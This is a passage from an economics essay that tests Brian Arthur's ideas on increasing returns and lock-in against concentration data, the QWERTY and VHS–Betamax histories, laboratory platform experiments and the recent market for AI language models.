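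Another objection is that new knowledge is getting harder to produce. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) measured research productivity by dividing a technology's rate of improvement by the research effort behind it. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

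The rising cost of new discoveries is a form of diminishing returns, but it isn't negative feedback in a market. It affects every firm, and firms can still reuse existing discoveries cheaply. Rising costs help followers if copying the leader costs much less than overtaking it, but they help the leader if each firm has to pay for its own progress, since fewer firms can then afford to continue. The second effect seems to have been stronger in chips. More than twenty companies could make the most advanced logic chips in the early 2000s, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could twenty years later.

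### Compatibility, training and the drug industry

Many knowledge-based products, most clearly drugs, need neither compatibility nor much training. *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) puts the average cost of developing an approved drug at $2.6 billion, including failures and the cost of capital. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) puts it at about half that. Most pills cost very little to make. But a blood-pressure pill works no better when other people take it too, and patients need no training to use it.

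Arthur counted drugs as high technology and pointed out that they exist within a network of doctors, testing laboratories and hospitals. That network serves rival drugs just as well, so it doesn't favour the leader. A better argument for positive feedback is that doctors learn from one another. In *Consumption Externalities and Diffusion in Pharmaceutical Markets*, Berndt, Pindyck and Azoulay (2003) found that wider use of an ulcer drug brand raised its value to later users and sped up its adoption. Even so, Zantac overtook Tagamet, which had reached the American market six years earlier.

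Patents provide a test of how strong this feedback is, because a drug protected by its large number of users should keep most of its sales when its patent expires. Generic copies fill about nine in ten American prescriptions. According to *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (2019), by the US Food and Drug Administration, generics sell for more than 95% below the brand's earlier price when six or more manufacturers compete. Despite huge research costs, the industry is also divided among many companies, unlike the market for operating systems, and none makes as much as a tenth of the world's drug sales.

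Some resource-based industries depend heavily on compatibility. Railways that carried coal and timber had to use the same gauge as neighbouring lines, and a gas field is worth little without a pipeline. Arthur could fairly answer that he described tendencies, and that a product needs only one strong mechanism to have increasing returns. But we still couldn't tell from a product's sector which mechanism it has, or whether that mechanism favours one firm.

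### Weighing the advantages against tastes

In the smooth model, the network benefit *b* and the training cost *T* both work in the leader's favour. Suppose that scarce inputs also make a product with the whole market cost *s* more per unit than a product with no users. If this extra cost grows in proportion to the product's lead and firms charge what each unit costs, the market tips when

*b* + *T* − *s* > 2*σ*.

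For example, if *b* is $40, *T* is $10 and *s* is $20, the net advantage is $30. The leader then settles at 93% of sales if *σ* is $10, but the two products share the market equally if *σ* is $20.

Arthur in effect claims that *b* and *T* are usually large and *s* small for knowledge-based products. That is plausible, but he says less about *σ*, which may also be larger for these products and have the opposite effect. Tastes in video games, design software and smartphones vary a good deal, whereas one tonne of copper is much like another. Differences in taste can keep a knowledge-based market shared even when its leader has a substantial advantage. Copper producers lack this protection, so their market stays shared almost entirely because of rising costs.

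### Estimates of returns to scale

In *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production* (1997), Susanto Basu and John Fernald estimated how much an industry's output rises when it uses 1% more of every input. In data on 34 industries from 1959 to 1989, output in a typical industry rose by about 1% or slightly less, which means returns to scale were constant or slightly diminishing, both in manufacturing and elsewhere.

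This is evidence against the idea that large-scale production is generally more efficient, but it hardly tests Arthur's claim. *Scale, Scope and the Reuse of Knowledge* (1999) distinguishes returns to scale, which relate inputs to output, from economies of scale. A software company that sells ten times as many copies of a finished program has much lower unit costs, even though it doesn't employ ten times as many programmers. Such estimates also leave out the benefit that buyers get from one another. Arthur told strategy+business that increasing returns in his sense are "not a scale phenomenon".

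### A century of American concentration

Another approach is to see whether large firms have pulled ahead most in knowledge-based industries. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, used American tax statistics from 1918 to 2018, which give the number of corporations in each size class and their total assets, sales or income. They fitted a curve to these classes to estimate how much the largest 1% of corporations held. Other interpolation methods gave almost identical results.

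The table shows the top 1%'s share of corporate assets in each sector. The last column gives 1% of the number of corporations in 2010.

| Sector | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s | Firms in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% | 1,370 |
| Construction | 42% | 43% | 63% | 7,180 |
| Mining | 54% | 78% | 93% | 400 |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% | 2,810 |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% | 22,730 |
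| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% | 12,260 |
| Finance | 66% | 82% | 96% | 8,920 |
| Utilities, transport and communications | 82% | 95% | 97% | 2,460 |

Agriculture fits Arthur's division well, since it was the least concentrated sector in all three periods. Mining does not fit, because it was always more concentrated than services, and its largest firms' share rose by 39 percentage points over the period. Manufacturing and mining became concentrated mostly before the 1970s, and services and trade mostly afterwards.

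Concentration has also risen outside the United States. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) found similar trends in sales, income and equity capital across ten advanced economies. According to NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026), the top 1%'s share of sales rose from around 50% in the 1950s and 1960s to between 70% and 80% by the 2010s in most countries with data. The largest 1% of employers had about half of all workers throughout. Large firms therefore increased their share of sales without increasing their share of workers. This is consistent with firms reusing designs and software, but also with firms replacing workers with machines.

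In the working paper, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022) tested the link with knowledge more directly by comparing the top 1%'s share in each industry with the fraction of the industry's investment that went into research and information technology. The next table shows how much more the top 1%'s share rose over twenty years in industries where that fraction rose by ten percentage points more.

| Industries compared | Extra rise in the top 1%'s share | Variation explained |
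|---|---|---|
| Main sectors | 4.1 points | 13% |
| Main sectors, after removing trends common to all | 2.7 points | 5% |
| Narrower industries | 1.0 point | 1% |
| Narrower industries, after removing common trends | 0.7 points | 1% |

Industries with larger increases in spending on research and computers tended to become more concentrated, as Arthur would expect. But the link is weak, especially among more narrowly defined industries, so the increase in spending alone is a poor predictor of how concentrated an industry will become.

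Even the weak link could exist only because large firms report their research spending more fully. The researchers therefore also looked at breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. In most of their comparisons, concentration rose more in industries with more breakthrough patents, even after they controlled for total patents. Industries that became more concentrated also grew faster, which is easier to explain by better technology than by large firms restricting output to raise prices.

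The working paper concluded that economies of scale had been getting stronger. The published version's abstract says only that large firms have become more important, a claim the data support better.

### What concentration can show about feedback

Concentration can rise without any firm benefiting from its lead. If thousands of firms start out equal, and each year a random half grow by 20% while the rest shrink by 20%, the largest 1% will hold about 9% of the market after 25 years and about 37% after a century. A large firm is no more likely to grow than a small one, so this market is closer to a Pólya urn than to a market in which positive feedback dominates. Kwon and colleagues doubted that random growth was the main explanation for rising concentration, because it can't easily account for the differences between industries. Still, the example shows that a rising share for the largest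 firms is not enough to demonstrate positive feedback.

The tax statistics also don't identify individual firms. If the largest solar manufacturer goes bankrupt and another replaces it, concentration may stay the same even though the old leader has lost its advantage. And the top 1% contains hundreds or thousands of firms, so competition for any one metal can be strong even with a top 1% share of 93% in mining.

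National concentration can also rise while local concentration falls. Suppose ten equal towns each have one independent shop, and a chain then opens a branch in every town and wins half the customers. The largest firm's national share rises from 10% to 50%, but each town now has two shops. Kwon and colleagues note that they measured the concentration of production, not market power.

The figures show that large firms have been growing in importance for a long time, and not only in high technology. They also make some other explanations less likely. Trade can't account for the whole rise, because manufacturing became concentrated mostly before American trade expanded rapidly in the 1970s. Kwon and colleagues also found no clear relationship between rising concentration and how actively the government enforced antitrust law. Testing for feedback would require following particular products over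 time and checking whether the leader wins a larger share of new buyers than its existing share.

### Sector or mechanism

We can learn something about how a market works from its sector. The ranking of the main American sectors by concentration hardly changed between the 1930s and the 2010s, so industries must have lasting features that favour larger or smaller firms. But concentration doesn't rise consistently from resource-based to knowledge-based sectors, since mining was more concentrated than services throughout.

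Sectors are also too mixed for Arthur's division to predict much. American Affairs' *The Knowledge Economy* argues that knowledge-intensive production now exists in every sector, even agriculture, but only as a fringe that leaves out most firms and workers. Corn farming and corn seed, for example, both belong to agriculture but have very different market structures. Many thousands of farmers grow corn, and none noticeably affects its price, while a handful of companies, protected by patents, supply most of the genetically modified seed.

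The specific feedback mechanism is therefore a better predictor than the sector. Operating systems, drugs and solar panels all required a lot of research, but only operating systems gave each new buyer a strong reason to choose what others had chosen. Arthur came close to this view in 1996, when he advised managers to work out which feedbacks were present in their market. His two worlds are still a useful first guess when nobody has measured those feedbacks, and they work best at the extremes, for wheat and operating systems.

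## How often markets lock in, and whether to the worse product

Stories about positive feedback often combine three claims: one product came to dominate a market, its dominance lasted, and a better rival was available. Each claim needs its own evidence. A product can win most of a market and lose it five years later, or keep it for decades because it is the best. Journalists and academics have often taken the third claim for granted. *Reason*'s "Typing Errors" (1996) quotes a *Los Angeles Times* writer who cited keyboards and video recorders as proof that market share and technical superiority "are rarely related".

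### Degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. The table illustrates them with imaginary contests between two video formats.

| Degree | What happens | Could people have done better? |
|---|---|---|
| First | The formats are equally good, and early luck decides which one everybody uses | No, because the other format was no better |
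| Second | Buyers choose the format that looks better, and its rival later turns out to have had more potential | No, because nobody knew this in time |
| Third | Most buyers prefer the rival, but each buys the leading format without realising that the others feel the same way | Yes |

Only third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error, and only if the gain from the better format exceeds the cost of getting people to choose it. Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that the first two degrees are common but knew of no convincing case of the third.

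Buyers who are all alike, as in the earlier example, all choose whichever technology is better at first, even if its rival would improve faster. Arthur's 1989 paper gives an example in which this leaves them worse off. Technology A is worth 10 to each of its first ten adopters, and its value rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 but rises by 3. If 100 people adopt A, they gain 1,450 in total, but they would have gained 1,750 from B.

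Liebowitz and Margolis replied that the result depends on what people know. If nobody can foresee B's later value, the choice of A is only second-degree path dependence. Anyone who can foresee it could buy the rights to B and subsidise its early adopters. With Arthur's numbers, the owner would have to pay just over 6 to each of the first ten buyers and just over 3 to each of the next ten, or about 90 in total. The owner could then charge the remaining 80 buyers up to 840 in total. Even if A also had an owner who cut its price, B's owner would have more to gain from winning.

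This solution requires a good forecast, enough money and a technology that someone can own. According to Puffert, Arrow thought Arthur's approach applied specifically to markets where people base their expectations on limited information. In such markets, a profit-seeking owner might back the wrong technology too.

The economic historian Paul David (2000) objected to the classification itself in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*. Third-degree path dependence requires that people could make themselves better off by switching, even after paying all the costs of doing so. But rational people who knew this would already have switched, so the definition almost guarantees that such cases are rare.

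David also argued that a cost that is unavoidable now may have been avoidable earlier. Suppose a million people use a product that is worth $100 less to each of them than its rival. Switching would cost each of them $150, so it makes sense for them to stay. But if a $1 million trial before the first sales would have shown which product was better, users have lost $100 million in total because nobody ran it. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this an avoidable error only if somebody at the time had good reason to think the trial worthwhile.

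### The typewriter keyboard

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its metal bars swung up from below and struck the paper where the typist could not see it. If two neighbouring bars rose in quick succession, they tended to jam. Sholes had started with an alphabetical keyboard, but by late 1872 he and his business partner, James Densmore, had arrived at a layout close to QWERTY. The arms maker Remington began manufacturing the machine the next year.

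David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that QWERTY's early lead was small. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers were developing typewriters that avoided jams, and some of these had the Ideal keyboard, whose main row contained ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of these jam-free typewriters also began to offer QWERTY.

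David attributed this to touch typing, which instructors developed in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Three conditions then led to lock-in:

- Technical interrelatedness: a typewriter was worth little to an office without a typist who knew its layout.
- Economies of scale in the whole system: as more offices bought QWERTY machines, more typists learned QWERTY, which made those machines more useful to the next office.
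- Investment that was hard to reverse: typists could not easily unlearn a layout, while manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply.

This is the mechanism described earlier for skills that workers can take from job to job. David also concluded that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". His main evidence was a keyboard that August Dvorak and William Dealey designed in the 1930s. According to US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists who switched to it became so much faster that the Navy recovered the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work.

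Liebowitz and Margolis attacked this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). As Galbraith and Kay point out in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), the Navy report was the work of Lieutenant Commander Dvorak himself, who stood to earn licence fees if the Navy adopted his keyboard. In 1956, Earl Strong tested 20 typists for the US government and found no case for switching, but Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias too. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cited found an advantage of no more than 2% to 6% for the Dvorak keyboard.

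If a keyboard saves 4% of typing time and retraining takes 100 hours, a typist must type for 2,500 hours to recover the time. So for most people who already know QWERTY, staying with it is not a mistake. The claim that QWERTY is much worse than an available rival has very little support. A beginner might still gain slightly from learning Dvorak's layout, but would often have to use other people's QWERTY keyboards.

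David's explanation of how QWERTY won has held up better. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that makers of rival typewriters could have trained typists for their customers. But Puffert notes that they gave no evidence that any did, whereas David had shown that independent instructors taught QWERTY.

### Was QWERTY an accident?

*QWERTY and the search for optimality* develops an argument Kay first published in 2013, that QWERTY was an excellent design for its time. The typebars hung in a ring, so some letters had to be next to each other. Kay argues that Sholes chose neighbours that rarely occur together in English words. Kay tested this by counting how often neighbouring typebars would have had to print consecutive letters in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words.

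| Layout | Pairs at risk of jamming |
|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 10,214 |
| Dvorak | 2,358 |
| QWERTY on the Remington No. 7 of 1896 | 238 |
| QWERTY in 1873 | 146 |
| A later layout by Sholes | 59 |

These figures are good evidence that QWERTY was not arranged at random. They also show that on the machines of the 1870s, the Dvorak layout would have put typists at risk of a jam about 16 times as often, so comparing the two layouts is unfair to the people who chose QWERTY then.

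But Kay acknowledges that this advantage applied only to machines whose bars struck from below. Soon after 1896, the Underwood company introduced a machine whose bars struck from the front. Such machines took over within a few years, and they used QWERTY even though it no longer suited the mechanism. Even Sholes could not displace QWERTY with his later layout, which Kay reconstructed from two patents Sholes applied for in 1881 and 1889. Kay thinks the industry was already locking in to QWERTY by then.

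Kay's findings therefore contradict the idea that QWERTY won by accident, but they fit the idea that it outlasted the reason for its success. David wrote in 2000 that path dependence does not require anyone to act randomly or foolishly. Remington's engineers had sensible reasons for their choices but did not foresee touch typing.

Galbraith and Kay went through about 600 letters and other papers in the Milwaukee Public Museum. The letters show that Sholes and Densmore wanted people to type fast, contrary to the popular story that they designed QWERTY to slow typists down. In November 1872, Densmore was already complaining that he had to unlearn the old keyboard, and he thought it would be better if all keyboards were alike.

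Galbraith and Kay also argue that the inventors protected their design with both patents and secrecy. Sholes's 1878 patent includes a drawing of the QWERTY keyboard but makes no legal claim to the layout. To patent it, he would have had to explain the principle behind it, which rivals could then have used to design other layouts. This is plausible, but the letters hardly mention the keyboard. Galbraith and Kay take this as a sign of secrecy, although the inventors may have thought other parts of the machine more important.

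Their case that QWERTY survives today on merit is weaker. They point out that anyone can now rearrange a computer's keys with software, yet almost nobody does. But software doesn't remove the need to retrain, which was the main obstacle in David's account. They also found that QWERTY lets typists alternate hands on many common letter combinations, but they counted only the ten most frequent pairs and the five most frequent triplets.

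Galbraith and Kay cite Arthur's 2013 published reply to Kay for the observation that the QWERTY debate had become a proxy for a dispute over the role of government. This may explain why so many people have argued about a few percentage points of typing speed. In *QWERTY in the Long Run*, Langlois (2009) criticised a later defence of David and asked the narrower question of whether the outcome was both regrettable afterwards and avoidable beforehand, which nobody has shown.

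### VHS and Betamax

Sony's Beta had the market to itself for more than a year, and VHS came from behind. Arthur was therefore mistaken when he wrote in 1990 that the two formats started at about the same time with roughly equal shares. He thought luck and corporate manoeuvring then tilted the market towards VHS. The table gives figures from Cusumano and colleagues.

| Year | Longest Beta recording | Longest VHS recording | Beta's share of production |
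|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 1 hour | – | 100% |
| 1976 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 61% |
| 1977 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 56% |
| 1978 | 3 hours | 4 hours | 40% |
| 1979 | 4.5 hours | 6 hours | 39% |

Sony had chosen a cassette the size of a paperback, while JVC, which developed VHS, had chosen a larger one that held more tape. The American company RCA had tested 200 recorders of its own design with customers in 1974 and concluded that people needed at least two hours of recording time. It turned Sony down, and in 1977 asked JVC's parent company, Matsushita, for a machine that could record a football game. Matsushita's engineers doubled the recording time to four hours in two months.

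Sony also limited its own distribution. It turned away Hitachi in 1975 and refused to make recorders for other companies to sell under their own names. JVC willingly took on partners, made recorders for other companies to sell under their own names, and let its partners help improve the design. In 1978, VHS producers could make about 126,000 machines a month, compared with 65,000 for the Beta group. By 1983–84, 40 brands sold VHS recorders and 12 sold Beta.

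Liebowitz and Margolis attribute VHS's victory over Betamax mainly to recording time, while Cusumano and colleagues emphasise alliances and mass production. The two explanations are hard to separate because the longer recording time helped Matsushita win RCA as a partner.

In the late 1970s, three quarters of American VCR owners bought no pre-recorded tapes, and they could get blank tapes in either format. Sales and rentals of pre-recorded tapes took off only after 1982, when VHS already had more than two thirds of production. Shops then had good reason to stock VHS, and Beta's share of production fell from 20% in 1984 to 4% in 1986. Cusumano and colleagues think that VHS would probably have won without rentals, but that Beta might have survived as a second format.

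Because of this timing, the case is also limited evidence for Liebowitz and Margolis's claim that a better product can overcome a rival's early lead. When VHS overtook Beta, users gained little from owning the more popular format. Sony's lead was also tiny relative to the market that followed. By the end of 1977, the two groups had made about 1.1 million recorders, less than half a percent of what they would make by 1988.

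There is no good evidence that VHS was the worse product. *Consumer Reports* found VHS picture quality better in two reviews, Beta better in one and no difference in a fourth. Cusumano and colleagues thought that Beta's picture might have been slightly better. Even if it was, buyers wanted longer recordings, and VHS almost always had the longer recording time.

VHS also won in every large market. In 1983, it had 75% of sales in the United States, 70% in Japan, 74% in Britain and 60% in West Germany. If luck had decided the outcome, different countries might have had different winners, but these markets were not independent because the same Japanese companies supplied most of them.

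Kattuman and Lewis used the Pólya urn to estimate when dominance, defined as an eventual share of at least 95%, became likely. They took each year's market shares and growth as a new starting point. Starting from 1977, they put the chance of dominance at no more than 13% for Beta and about 2% for VHS. Beta's chance had fallen almost to zero by 1979. VHS's chance rose sharply between 1979 and 1980, dropped as market growth slowed, and rose again between 1982 and 1984.

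According to this estimate, an observer in 1977 could not have predicted that either format would dominate. But the leader's share does not tend to rise in a Pólya urn, whereas VHS gained share every year until 1988. This suggests that VHS had stronger feedback than the urn assumes or some continuing advantage, so the true chance of dominance was probably higher than estimated.

### Platform markets in the laboratory

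People can dispute which product was better in historical cases, but researchers can decide that in advance in an experiment. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, let participants choose between two platforms with network effects, comparable to rival online auction sites. They ran 60 contests, and in some the worse platform had a monopoly for the first third. Every market tipped to a single platform, and it was never the worse one.

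Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, took this experiment as further support for his view that QWERTY effects have no economic significance. The experiment does show that a head start and a network effect are not enough to trap people in a bad choice, but his conclusion goes too far because the result depends on details of the set-up.

*Ongoing quest for QWERTY* (2012) first reproduced the finding that participants almost always chose the better platform, then raised what they earned when they failed to coordinate. After that, they no longer chose the better platform so consistently, even though the changes affected neither which platform was better nor which was safer by standard measures. *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) also found that markets tipped to the better platform, but in cases where the platforms differed mainly in quality.

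Bozzo (2009) objected that the payoffs in the original experiment left out some of Arthur's mechanisms, such as products that improve through use. He thought an experiment with payoffs closer to Arthur's could easily produce lock-in.

Group size also matters, because a small group is much more likely than a large market to escape a bad choice by luck. Suppose everyone starts on the worse platform, moving is worthwhile only if at least half the group moves at the same time, and each person independently tries the better platform in 40% of rounds. In a group of four, at least two people will move in 52% of rounds, so the group will soon discover that moving is worthwhile. In a group of 1,000, the chance that at least 500 will move in a given round is less than one in a billion.

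In large markets, however, sellers can also help buyers escape lock-in by advertising, cutting prices or giving products away to early users. The experiments are therefore best read as evidence that people can often coordinate on a product they know to be better. They are weaker evidence about markets in which nobody is sure which product is better, like those in the information contagion experiments described earlier.

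### How often leaders change

Economists can estimate how often markets lock in by following many markets and seeing whether their leaders last. Famous cases can't show how often it happens, because economists tend to study a market when someone suspects that the wrong product won. In *Does Quality Win?*, Gerard Tellis, Eden Yin and Rakesh Niraj (2009) followed 19 categories of computer products and services. They found that market leaders changed often, usually after a different product became the best, and that the first product on the market did not generally dominate. Network effects existed, but they tended to strengthen the advantage of better products.

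This is the strongest evidence that lasting dominance by a worse product is uncommon, at least in computing. A new user who sees that one product is better may expect others to see this and choose it too, so a network effect can speed up a change of leader as well as prevent one. But the categories came from a period when computers were improving quickly and first-time buyers kept arriving. Leaders may be harder to displace in markets that change more slowly. Some leaders in computing have also lasted, such as Windows, which has been the most popular desktop operating system since the early 1990s.

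The findings also depend on how well the researchers measured quality. Reviewers may prefer a program partly because they already know it, and a market leader can afford to spend more on improvements. If so, some of the apparent effect of quality on market share is actually an effect of market share on measured quality.

### How long a lock-in lasts

A market leader that was later replaced may still have been locked in, since David defined lock-in as a state that a market cannot leave without an outside shock. One such shock was the arrival of microwave transmission in the 1950s, which undermined the rules that had protected the American telephone monopoly. The government eventually broke up AT&T.

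We can't test whether a market was locked in if we blame a shock every time a leader falls. A more useful measure is how big a shock it took to displace the leader. Beta lost its lead to VHS, a very similar machine with a longer tape, so it was not locked in. VHS stayed dominant until DVDs replaced tapes in the early 2000s, as one would expect of a locked-in product.

Arthur thought that a lock-in lasts only as long as its wave of technology. This makes lock-in less alarming, but a wave can last for decades, and some products outlast their wave. QWERTY carried over from mechanical typewriters to electric ones, then to computers and phones, because people kept their typing skills when they replaced their machines. Railway gauge has also survived the change from horse-drawn carts to high-speed trains.

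Keeping an old choice can be expensive even if switching would cost more. David pointed out that people spend a great deal on repairs and workarounds for old choices, such as the software fixes needed before the year 2000, and usually count that work as progress. But to judge whether another choice would have been better, we have to imagine how an entire industry would have developed around it, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

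David advised governments to keep options open for longer, so that people can learn more before a market locks in, and not to try to pick winners. Arthur's 1983 suggestion that a government should support a technology early depends on the government already knowing which one to support. Waiting, however, leaves early users without a common standard. It is most worthwhile when information is arriving quickly and the choice will be expensive to reverse.

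## The conditions applied to the market for AI models

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, seems at first to belong entirely to Arthur's knowledge world. A company spends billions of dollars developing it and can then sell its answers to millions of customers. But the companies that make these models sell in three markets, and the conditions for positive feedback differ between them:

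- Chatbots for the public, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Many people use them free, and others pay a monthly subscription.
- Model access for developers, who build models into their own software and pay by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word.
- Workplace agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which carry out longer tasks using a company's own files and systems.

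### Changes of leader since 2023

ChatGPT had almost no competition in the public market when it came out in November 2022. By August 2026 it had more than 1 billion weekly users, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Google's Gemini app had become a large competitor, passing 1 billion monthly users in the same month. ChatGPT was probably still well ahead, because a monthly count includes people who open an app only once or twice.

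The best data on developers come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives them access to hundreds of models through one account. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracks each model maker's share of the tokens on OpenRouter through 2025. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year. Google's then rose to just above 40%, and xAI took the lead after it released a coding model in late August. The ten most popular models in December had about 60% of all tokens, and none of them existed in February.

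On OpenRouter, first Anthropic and then Google lost share while leading, the opposite of what happens when positive feedback dominates.

But OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) estimated its sales at just over $200,000 a day in April 2025, or about $73 million a year. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that businesses' spending on model access had reached $8.4 billion by the middle of that year. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies, and they may have chosen a marketplace because they like to compare models. Token counts also differ from spending. In one week of August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, in a quarter when Anthropic's revenue grew by 47%.

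OpenAI, the early leader, also lost ground among larger companies. The most quoted figures come from a Menlo Ventures survey. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share of these companies' spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. The exact shares deserve some caution because, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* points out, Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic and surveyed only 495 people.

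Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, used a standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. A market of two equal firms would have an index of 5,000, and a market of five would have 2,000.

Workplace agents are too new to have a comparable history. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with its Codex agents in April and May. That November, the Menlo survey put Anthropic's share of spending on coding models at 54%.

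### What other users add

AI models have almost none of the direct network effects that telephones and messaging apps have. Someone who drafts letters with ChatGPT gains nothing directly when a stranger starts using it, though colleagues who share projects or instructions have some reason to use the same product.

Developers can imitate each other, since OpenRouter publishes a ranking of the most used models and many developers look at it. But a developer can try a new model on her own tasks in an afternoon for a few dollars, so she doesn't need to rely on what others chose. The ranking hasn't kept old models at the top. Fradkin found that improved models gained users quickly and that demand for them settled within weeks.

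A company has more reason to imitate others when it chooses a workplace agent. It must connect the agent to its systems, decide what the agent may do and train its staff, and it may take months to find out whether the agent works well. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop for economists, reports that such fixed costs drive firms' decisions about automation. Like an airline buying its first aircraft, a cautious company will tend to pick an agent that others have already tested.

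### Interchangeable connections

Software sends requests to a model through a programming interface, which specifies the format of requests and answers. OpenAI's early format became so common that many rivals also accept it, so the same software can work with different companies' models. For example, *Who Leads and Who Collects*, a 2026 experiment, used the OpenAI-compatible interface to have four companies' models set prices in a simulated market. All four received identical prompts, and the same program read their answers.

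A rival that accepts requests in OpenAI's format has in effect built an adapter, like Honeywell's for IBM programs. A developer can send the rival's model the same requests, but its answers may differ in quality, so the developer still has to check how well it does the job.

Tools could have created an indirect network effect. An agent is more useful if it can read a company's calendar, search its database and file its invoices. If toolmakers had to write a separate connection for each model, they would have started with the most popular one. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. Linking ten AI products to a hundred tools would take 1,000 separate connections, but only 110 implementations of a shared standard, one for each product and tool.

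All models therefore share most of the benefit of a new tool, much as any stereo could play a new record. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that products still differ in how they handle log-ins, choice of model and the user's screen. If a company moves its agents to another maker, the tools may connect but the permissions and working habits may not carry over.

The makers of open-weight models publish the trained model itself, so anyone with enough computing power can run or adapt it. In late 2025, OpenRouter customers could get each of 14 such models from at least ten companies. A customer who dislikes one host can switch to another and keep the same model. The coding company Cursor built its own model, Composer 2.5, on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

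Open models cost about 90% less than closed models that score equally well on standard tests, according to Demirer and colleagues. Yet open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) attributes the premium for closed models to reliability, integration and switching costs. Switching costs are a weak explanation on OpenRouter, which is designed to make switching easy. Differences in quality that the tests don't measure are more likely to matter there.

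Buyers also respond only moderately to price differences between hosts of the same model. In a preliminary estimate by Demirer and colleagues, a host that cut its price by 10% processed just over 10% more tokens in the short run. If customers cared only about price and checked prices constantly, nearly all of them would move to the cheapest host. Some probably value speed and reliability, while others, like many users of Google's search engine, may not be looking at alternatives.

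### Tastes and tasks

No model was the favourite for every purpose. In December 2025, Google's models led in just over half of the 12 kinds of work that OpenRouter tracks, such as law, translation and marketing. Anthropic's models had led in programming until xAI released its coding model. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, also found no dominant model and concluded that price alone explained little about usage.

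Customers also differ in how capable a model they need. Ninety per cent of tokens went through models that scored about 0.6 or lower on an index of test results, when the best available model scored above 0.7. Programmers chose models near the top of the index, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones.

These differences raise *σ*, the spread of tastes in the smooth model, so a leader needs a larger advantage before the market tips. The differences may shrink if one model becomes both the best and the cheapest at everything. *State of AI* predicts that customers will become more sensitive to price as models converge in quality, which would lower *σ* and make any cost advantage matter more.

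### The cost of research and the cost of an answer

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and its prospectus breaks down its costs. The table covers the first half of 2026. It takes the totals from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and the cost of serving customers from Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). "Compute" here means the use of chips and data centres.

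| | Billions of dollars | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 100% |
| Compute to answer customers' requests | 2.4 | 15% |
| All other compute and infrastructure | 6.5 | 40% |

Most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and development, as Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Suppose a rival has half of Anthropic's sales, the same cost per request and the same $6.5 billion of other compute spending. That $6.5 billion would take 80% of the rival's revenue, and all its compute would take 95%. Size is therefore a large advantage for a company that must pay for its research out of AI sales.

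Two things limit this advantage. Google and Meta can fund research from their advertising businesses, so they can keep competing even if their AI sales are smaller. A leading model also usually keeps its lead for only a few months, so a company has to keep paying for new research, whereas Microsoft could spread one large expense on Windows over many years of sales.

Research spending also resembles the spending in Sutton's theory, which rises as a market grows and keeps the number of firms small. Between April and December 2025, the number of companies with closed models on OpenRouter stayed at ten while the market grew rapidly. The number with open models kept rising and reached 75.

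Followers can often catch up for less than the leader spent. They can read published research, hire the leader's staff or train a small model to imitate a larger one's answers (distillation). According to Demirer and colleagues, the price of a model as capable as GPT-4, the best available in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. Du found that prices of the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years, while those of the most advanced models showed no steady fall. A developer can therefore charge a premium for a better model only until others match it.

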